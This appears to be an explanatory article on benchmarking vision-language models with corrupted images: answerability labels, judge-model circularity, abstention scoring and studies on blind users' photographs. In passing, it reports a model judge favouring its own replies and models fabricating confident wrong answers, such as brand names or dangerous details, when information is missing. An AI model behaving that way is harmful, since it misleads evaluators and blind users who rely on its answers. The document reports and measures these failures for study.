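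One of the 12 types is a definite answer to a question about a blurry or ambiguous image, such as a made-up date when the real one is unreadable. This was among the three hardest types for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 also gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 65.9% of the samples. If it were equally inconsistent about answerability, many labels would depend on which run the builder kept.

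Giving the judges object detection, depth estimates and a fixed sequence of checks raised their accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this took 64 to 124 seconds per sample, longer than the 47 seconds VizWiz workers needed to caption an image and mark its flaws. The videos were harder to judge than still images, so a judge of still images could be faster and more accurate. Newer models may also do better.

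In the paper, GPT-5.4 preferred its own reply to the reference reply in 94.2% of comparisons, whichever came first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treat this as bias. Some of it may be, but the paper doesn't establish that the reference replies were better, and a strong model may sometimes have written the more useful one. The greater danger for answerability labels is that two models might overlook the same details, which is a separate problem from a model preferring its own replies.

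### When the judge shares the tested model's weakness

Using a model to decide what other models should be able to see is circular. If neither the tested model nor the predictor can read faint print, the predictor will label the question unanswerable, and the benchmark will not count a failure it was meant to detect.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose people can still answer 800 corrupted questions and the tested model gets 160 of them wrong, a failure rate of 20%. The judge wrongly labels 80 of the 800 unanswerable, and the builder removes those 80.

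| Where the judge's 80 mistakes fall | Model failures left | Questions left | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 144 | 720 | 20% |
| All on questions the model got wrong | 80 | 720 | 11% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second it misses half of the model's failures. It would also give higher scores to models that fail on the same questions as the judge than to equally good models that fail on other questions.

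VAD-R's labels may favor Qwen models. One Qwen model wrote the candidate questions and labels, another checked the unanswerable ones, and the filter for predictable wording used features from a third. He and Chen then tested Qwen models on VAD-R. If Qwen models tend to miss the same small details, some questions labeled unanswerable may be answerable, and a Qwen model would get credit for declining to answer them. The human check of 100 questions limits how common such errors can be, but it is too small to show whether they favor one family of models.

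Using a judge model from another company may help, but models from different companies can be trained on similar data and shrink images in similar ways. A classifier trained on people's judgments of corrupted images is safer in principle, because it learns to predict what people can see. It can still fail on printed text that its image features don't capture.

A builder can measure the overlap by taking questions that people can still answer and comparing how often the judge outputs "unanswerable" when the tested model is wrong and when it is right. In the table's first row, both rates are 10%. In the second, the rate is 50% when the model is wrong and 0% when it is right. A large gap is a warning, although some of it may come from pictures that are hard for both models and people.

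### Letting a predictor sort the cases

A defensible compromise is to let a predictor sort the cases and have people label the uncertain ones:

1. People label a random sample of corrupted pictures and questions, using the relabeling procedure described earlier.
2. The builder trains a predictor on part of this sample and tests it on the rest, keeping all versions of a picture in the same part.
3. The predictor estimates the probability that each remaining answer is gone. Cases below 5% get the provisional label "kept", and cases above 95% get "removed".
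4. People label everything in between.
5. People also label a random audit sample from each of the two automatic groups, without seeing the prediction.

The predictor can use information that no VizWiz classifier had, such as the clean image, the type and strength of the corruption, and an outline of the answer region. For printed text, the width of the blur relative to the height of the letters is probably more informative than a general quality score. This kind of predictor is suited to judging whether a corruption keeps or removes the answer, but people should label images with corruptions that can change the correct answer, such as mirroring.

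The audit shows whether the automatic labels are good enough. If people disagree with 6 of 300 labels in a group, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The interval is wider if many of the 300 cases come from the same questions. For each tested model, the builder should also compare the label error rate on cases the model got right with the rate on cases it got wrong, because the rate among the model's failures can be much higher than 2% even when the overall rate is 2%.

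The audit can also correct the totals. If group $g$ contains a share $w_g$ of all cases, and people find that a share $r_g$ of its audited cases have lost their answers, the share of removed answers in the whole suite is

$$\sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

For example, suppose 45% of cases are automatically labeled "kept", 15% are automatically labeled "removed", and people label the other 40%. People find that the answer is gone in 4% of the first group, 94% of the second and 35% of the third. The corrected total is $0.45 \times 0.04 + 0.15 \times 0.94 + 0.40 \times 0.35$, or 29.9%. This corrects the average but not the individual labels, so a builder who wants to train models on the labels or discuss particular errors should have people check those cases.

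Sorting saves money only if the predictor can settle enough cases. The table below uses the earlier rate of $0.132 per judgment, with five judgments per case. Besides the uncertain cases, it includes an assumed 500 cases for training and testing the predictor and 600 for the audit.

| Method | 200 questions (5,000 cases) | 2,000 questions (50,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything | $3,300 | $33,000 |
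| Bisecting the severities, no predictor | $1,320 to $1,980 | $13,200 to $19,800 |
| Predictor leaves 40% to people | $2,046 | $13,926 |
| Predictor leaves 20% to people | $1,386 | $7,326 |

For the small suite, bisecting without a predictor takes about as little work as using one. For the large suite, a predictor clearly saves work only if it can label most cases reliably, and the results on UNK-VQA give little reason to expect that without training on the suite itself. A weaker predictor can still help with bisecting if it is used to choose which severity to show people first. A bad choice adds a round of judgments but doesn't determine any label.

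## Scoring models when some questions have lost their answers

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly from the clean images and 60% from blurred copies. Answerability labels show how much of the 20-point drop is due to the model. Let $u$ be the share of questions whose answer the blur removed. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the questions that people can still answer, and $g$ the rate at which its guesses on the other questions happen to match the old answers. Its accuracy against the old answers is

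$$(1-u)\,a + u\,g$$

With $u = 20\%$ and $g = 10\%$, this gives $0.60 = 0.8a + 0.02$, so $a = 72.5\%$. If the model's clean accuracy on the questions that are still answerable was also 80%, it lost only 7.5 points on them. Model failures then account for $0.8 \times 7.5 = 6$ points of the 20-point total drop, and removed answers account for the other $0.2 \times (80 - 10) = 14$.

The result depends heavily on both estimates:

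| Answers removed ($u$) | Lucky guesses ($g$) | Accuracy where people can still answer ($a$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 68.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 81.4% |

Random guessing on four-option questions gives a guessing rate of 25%. In the last row, $a$ is higher than the clean accuracy. Blur is unlikely to have helped the model that much, so a value like this suggests that $u$ is too high or that the removed questions were harder to begin with.

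The calculation assumes that both groups of questions were equally easy when the images were clean. Questions about small print probably lose their answers first, and they may also be the hardest for models. If the model's clean accuracy was 60% on the questions that later lost their answers, it must have been 85% on the others, since $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.80$. In that case, the model lost 12.5 points on the questions that people can still answer, instead of 7.5.

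A builder who has a label for every question doesn't need this assumption or the formula. They can count the model's correct answers on the questions that people can still answer, and compare that with its count on the same questions with the clean images. The formula is for builders who have only the total score and an estimate of $u$, for instance from relabeling a random sample.

Using the same questions matters even more when comparing severities. For example, a suite might have equal numbers of questions about text and color. At severity 2, people can answer all of them, and the model gets 50% of the text questions and 93% of the color questions right, or 71.5% overall. At severity 5, nobody can read the text, so only the color questions count, and the model gets 88% of those right. Its accuracy on answerable questions rises from 71.5% to 88% even though it does worse on the color questions.

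### Two scores instead of one

A single accuracy figure should give way to two scores:

- accuracy where people can still answer, with an abstention counted as an error
- the abstention rate where people can no longer answer

The first score uses the questions labeled "kept", and can include those labeled "changed" if the builder has replaced the stored answer. The second uses the questions labeled "removed". The "unclear" questions are best left out of both scores and reported separately. Reporting how often the model abstains on answerable questions also helps, because the first score doesn't show whether an error was a wrong answer or a needless refusal.

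In this invented example, a corruption has removed the answers to 20% of the questions. Model A abstains on exactly these questions. Model B never abstains, and 15% of its guesses on these questions match the old answers.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the old answers | 59.2% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Accuracy where people can still answer | 74% | 72% | 0% |
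| Abstention where they cannot | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Decision utility | 79.2% | 57.6% | 20% |
| Effective reliability | 38.4% | 15.2% | 0% |

Model B wins on the old answers although it is worse on both of the recommended scores.

The last two rows each combine answering and abstaining in one number. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines decision utility as the share of questions on which the model answers correctly or abstains when it should. It also reports effective reliability, an older measure that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining.

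Decision utility depends on the mix of questions. In a VizWiz test with 346 answerable and 166 unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains gets 32.4%. With more unanswerable questions, the same useless model would score higher. Effective reliability avoids this problem, but it requires choosing a penalty for wrong answers, and a wrong medicine name is surely worse than a wrong shirt color. Readers can weigh the errors themselves if they have the two separate scores, so these should accompany any combined score.

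### How VQA accuracy pays for abstaining

VizWiz results usually rely on the accuracy formula of VQA 1.0, which compares a model's reply $r$ with the replies of ten annotators:

$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who replied } r}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official version leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. A reply therefore scores 30% if it matches one annotator, 60% if it matches two, 90% if it matches three, and 100% if it matches four or more.

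This rule suits ordinary answers, because people word the same answer differently, but it also treats "unanswerable" as an answer like any other. For the medicine bottle described earlier, two of the ten annotators replied "unanswerable", so a model gets 60% for abstaining even though VizWiz labels the question answerable. The problem is worse for the bus pass, because at most two annotators wrote its date the same way. A model that reads the date gets at most 60%, while a model that abstains gets 90% for matching the three annotators who replied "unanswerable".

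Of the first 75 validation questions in the Hugging Face copy, four have exactly one reply of "unanswerable", eight have exactly two, and 51 have at least three. A model that always replies "unanswerable" would score about 75% on them. Only 56% of these questions count as unanswerable under the VizWiz rule, so about 19 points come from credit on questions labeled answerable.

These 75 questions include a far higher share of unanswerable ones than the full validation set, where the share is 32%. A model that always replies "unanswerable" earns full credit on every question where at least half of the annotators gave that reply, so it should score at least 32% on the full set, plus partial credit on some other questions. The exact score can be computed from the full annotation files and should be reported as a baseline with any VizWiz result. If the files keep "unsuitable image" as a separate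 reply, the baseline will be lower, because a model can match only one of the two strings.

In a corruption suite, the score of a model that always abstains depends on which annotator replies the builder uses. The score is close to zero at every severity if the builder keeps the replies to the clean images, but it rises with severity if the builder collects new replies to the corrupted images, because more annotators decline to answer. A model that abstains more often as the images get worse could then appear to improve.

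A simple remedy, for questions that people can answer, is to delete the refusals from the stored replies and score the model against the rest, so that abstaining earns nothing. For questions whose answer the corruption removed, the builder records only whether the model abstained. Deleting refusals can leave fewer than ten replies, so the formula's divisor of 3 may need adjusting. Replies that differ only in wording should count as the same answer.

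### Product photographs that people could identify

*It's trained by non-disabled people* provides the best measurement of model failure on real flawed photographs. Its main experiment used the 1,859 VizWiz product pictures left after the selection cited earlier as evidence of lost answers. Of these, 729 had no flaws and 1,130 did.

A picture counted as flawless if at least four of the five crowdworkers reported no flaws and no single flaw had more than one vote. A flawed picture needed four votes, a much stricter requirement than the two that Chiu and colleagues used, so the flawed group contains few pictures with only slight blur. The researchers went back to two votes to decide which flaws a selected picture had, except for rotation. Two researchers judged rotation again by eye and marked a picture as rotated if both found the product turned more than 45 degrees from its natural position.

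Four vision-language models then described every picture from the same prompt. Four researchers judged the resulting 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written a caption or which flaws the crowdworkers had marked. A caption was correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety, such as "light red" for kidney beans, and contained no serious fabrication. On a shared sample of 200 captions, the researchers agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

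| Pictures | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed pictures | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
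| All with several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1's fall from 98.5% to 74.9% is model failure in the sense used here, because the researchers kept only pictures in which they could identify the product. This design makes $u$ in the formula close to zero. Suppose they had also kept the 566 rejected pictures and known the right answers, and GPT-4.1 had guessed 10% of them correctly. Its accuracy on flawed pictures would have been $(846 + 57)/1{,}696$, or 53%, and the drop would have looked like 45 points instead of 24.

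Some of the 24 points may still be unfair to the model. The researchers used online searches and spent more than three months on the flawed pictures. In one photograph of a 12-pack of soda, all four models recognized the "Zero" but none could identify the brand, Sprite. Three answered Pepsi and GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper. A crowdworker with only a minute might have failed on some of these pictures too. But the models could have said that the brand was not visible instead of naming a wrong one.

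The flawed and flawless pictures also show different products, so the assumption that they would be equally easy if photographed well needs checking. Large panels of text, such as nutrition labels, appear in 12% of the flawed pictures and 5% of the flawless ones. But GPT-4.1 scored only 73.9% on flawed pictures with neither a text panel nor a rounded label, so these features don't explain the drop.

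Rotation gives especially clear evidence of model failure. People can turn a picture upright, and rotation hardly changes how often they can answer VizWiz questions. Molmo's accuracy was 34.5% on pictures whose only flaw was rotation and 86.8% on flawless ones. The first figure is rough because it comes from just 55 pictures, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each flaw changes the odds of a correct caption. They report that blur lowers the odds by 88%, but this can mean a much smaller drop in probability. For GPT-4.1 and a product with an ordinary label, the regression estimates a 97% chance of a correct caption without flaws and an 82% chance with blur.

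They conclude that a second flaw makes less difference than the first. That is true of the odds but not always of the accuracy. Blur alone lowers GPT-4.1's accuracy by 20 points and rotation alone lowers it by 9, but the two together lower it by 41. Only 75 pictures have both flaws, so the margin of error is about 11 points. Still, a builder who tests one corruption at a time could easily miss such a case. For blur with bad framing, the combined loss is 27 points, less than the 35-point sum of the separate losses.

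All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The researchers left out expiration dates and ingredient lists because they could not reliably read them in these pictures. The study therefore measures only whether models can identify a product, which usually requires reading the largest print on the package.

### CLIP on images from blind users

An earlier study found a gap of similar size, but it is much harder to interpret. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on choosing which of several objects an image showed. The images came from two collections by blind and low-vision people (ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification) and two collections of web photographs (MS-COCO and Open Images), with 80,000 to 100,000 images from each. Average accuracy was 15 points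 lower on the images from blind and low-vision people, and the gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

Part of this gap comes from the objects being photographed rather than image quality. ORBIT consists of videos of objects that matter to their owners, including guide canes and Braille devices. In videos that show an object by itself, CLIP recognized 41.8% of the objects that assist blind people and 58.9% of the others. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large training sets and found that assistive objects appear 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. CLIP may never have learned what a liquid level indicator looks like, in which case a sharper picture wouldn't help.

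They also found that image quality matters, especially occlusion and lighting. But nobody checked whether people could recognize the object in each ORBIT frame. The label presumably applies to the whole video, so a frame would keep it even if the object was out of view. Some of CLIP's errors may therefore be on images that no longer contain the answer, and the 15 points can't be attributed to model failure the way GPT-4.1's 24 points can.

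### Whether models abstain when the answer is gone

The second recommended score requires models that are able and allowed to abstain. Whether they abstain depends heavily on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran nine models on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, with visual contrastive decoding and no instruction about abstaining. The models abstained 3 times in 21,816 replies.

Contrastive decoding is meant to reduce invented details. At each step, the program compares the model's scores for possible next words given the real image, $c$, with its scores given a noisy copy, $r$, and picks the next word using

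$$(1+\alpha)\,c - \alpha\, r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This favors words that the real image supports. When the prompt invites the model to abstain, however, the noisy copy makes abstaining more attractive than the real image does, so the subtraction pushes abstention down. Zhang and colleagues instead use $c' + \alpha(c - r)$, where $c'$ is the score from the real image with the invitation and the other two scores come from prompts without it. On the 512 VizWiz questions, two versions of this method beat the strongest alternative by 7.4 and 8.4 points of decision utility on average. Effective reliability also improved over ordinary contrastive decoding on all nine models, so the gain isn't just credit for abstaining.

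A test builder should tell every model in the same words that it may abstain, and publish those words along with the decoding settings. Otherwise, a low abstention rate may only mean that nobody told the model it could abstain.

According to *It's trained by non-disabled people*, allowing a model to abstain is not enough. The paper cites an earlier test on similarly poor photographs, in which the best abstention prompt reached an accuracy of 0.78. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many questions were unanswerable. If the share was about 28%, as in VizWiz, a model that never abstained would be right about whether to answer 72% of the time.

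Prakash and colleagues ran four open models (Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and two versions of LLaVA) on all 4,319 VizWiz validation questions. They prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" if the image was too unclear or didn't contain the answer. The models were correct on 77.4% of the unanswerable questions and 45.9% of the answerable ones, or 56% overall. Correct abstentions made up 44% of the correct replies. A model that always abstained would have scored 32% overall.

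The 77.4% would be less impressive if the models also abstained on many answerable questions. Prakash and colleagues repeated every question with a blank image, which allows an indirect check. On answerable questions, the reply stayed the same only 22.4% of the time. A model that abstains on a photograph should nearly always abstain on a blank image too, so the models can't have abstained on much more than 22.4% of answerable questions. The other errors on these questions must be mostly wrong answers, or correct answers that failed the exact-match scoring because they were worded differently.

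These model results come from natural photographs with every kind of flaw, so they don't show whether a model abstains because it can't read a particular date or because the whole picture looks bad. The second reason would be the kind of shortcut He and Chen warned about.

Filtering by confidence can also remove some wrong replies. When Prakash and colleagues kept only the 60% of replies in which each model was most confident, accuracy rose from 54–61% to 67–72%, though more than a quarter of the remaining replies were still wrong. The researchers then tried to repair replies by sharpening the image, telling the model not to guess, or asking it to describe the image first, depending on how earlier tests had affected the reply. On VizWiz, these repairs made all four models 0.6 to 3.1 points less accurate.

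### Abstention under progressive damage

Unlike VizWiz, a corruption suite can test models on the same image as it goes from clean to completely black. Hao and Floresca did this with medical images in the study cited earlier. They tried three models, but only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images to be worth following. On most of the datasets, LLaVA-Med answered with the same letter for nearly every image, and Ovis abstained on nearly everything or always chose one letter.

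The three datasets contain photographs of retinas, photographs of skin lesions, and radiology images with yes/no questions. Every question included an explicit option to abstain. The table shows MedGemma's results at the boundary, where always giving the same answer would have been right at least as often as MedGemma was both right and confident.

| Images | Corruption | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
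|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Retina | blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Skin lesions | noise | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | blur | 100% | 65.0% |
| Radiology | noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology | blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |

At the last step the image is completely black, so any answer is unjustified, which isn't necessarily true at the boundary. MedGemma abstained at this step on all 256 retina questions, 15 of the 128 radiology questions, and none of the 346 skin-lesion questions. It chose option A for every black skin image and still scored 18.5%, because A was the right answer for 64 of them. A constant reply can match the old answers quite often, which is why $g$ should be measured.

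MedGemma's perfect result on black retina images depended on the order of the answer options. When Hao and Floresca reversed the order, or moved the option to abstain to the middle, the model abstained on none of the images. Because the same model could get 100% or 0% for abstention with a single fixed order, a multiple-choice suite should vary the position of that option and report the average.

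### Giving the right reason

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. If a blind person asks for the date on a milk carton but photographs the back, the useful advice is to turn the carton around, whereas if the date is in view but blurred, the useful advice is to hold the phone still. *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,413 videos by visually impaired people and found that current models could not distinguish missing information from poor capture, which led them to make up dangerous answers. VizWiz annotators often confused the two as well, so a fair test needs synthetic corruptions, where the test's builder knows why a question can't be answered.

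Blind users want to know why a photograph isn't good enough. *It's trained by non-disabled people* includes a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in March 2025, and only six felt very or extremely confident that they knew the reason. One wrote, "It's not enough to just say the photo's not of good quality". A test builder can score the reason separately from the decision to abstain, so that a model gets some credit for declining even when the reason it gives is wrong.

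### Predicting the damage in advance

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked more recent models to predict how much their accuracy would fall as images got worse. They tested 27 open models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model saw three example questions with images at one level of damage and estimated how many of 100 such questions it would get right. The images were damaged by lower resolution, blur, JPEG compression, occlusion or noise, and the questions involved reading text or charts, finding small details, or recognizing attributes such as color.

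Kim and Moon compared each predicted drop with the real one. Their reference was the average drop of the other open models, which can be known without asking the model. In every condition, this reference was more accurate than nearly every model's own prediction. For blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the open models' predictions were on average 15 points further from the real drop than the reference was. For the best proprietary models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was only 2 and 3 points.

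The scoring may partly explain the open models' errors in predicting their own accuracy under blur and occlusion. Nearly all of these models predicted that their accuracy would fall, and most predicted too large a drop, often to zero. Their actual accuracy fell only to the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions. A model that predicts it will be unable to read anything could reasonably predict zero accuracy, but scoring against the original answers still credits its lucky guesses. With answerability labels, Kim and Moon could have separated predictions that were too pessimistic from those that correctly anticipated unanswerable questions.

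The probability that a model assigns to its own replies was somewhat more informative than its stated predictions. Kim and Moon tested whether this probability indicated which models lose more accuracy than others on particular tasks as resolution falls. Across 16 open models, after they removed what all models have in common, the correlation averaged 0.23, compared with 0.13 for the stated predictions. Both correlations are weak, and the uncertainty range for the second includes zero. A threshold on this probability might help determine when a model should abstain, but a builder would have to set it using human-labeled questions, including some that the corruption has made unanswerable.
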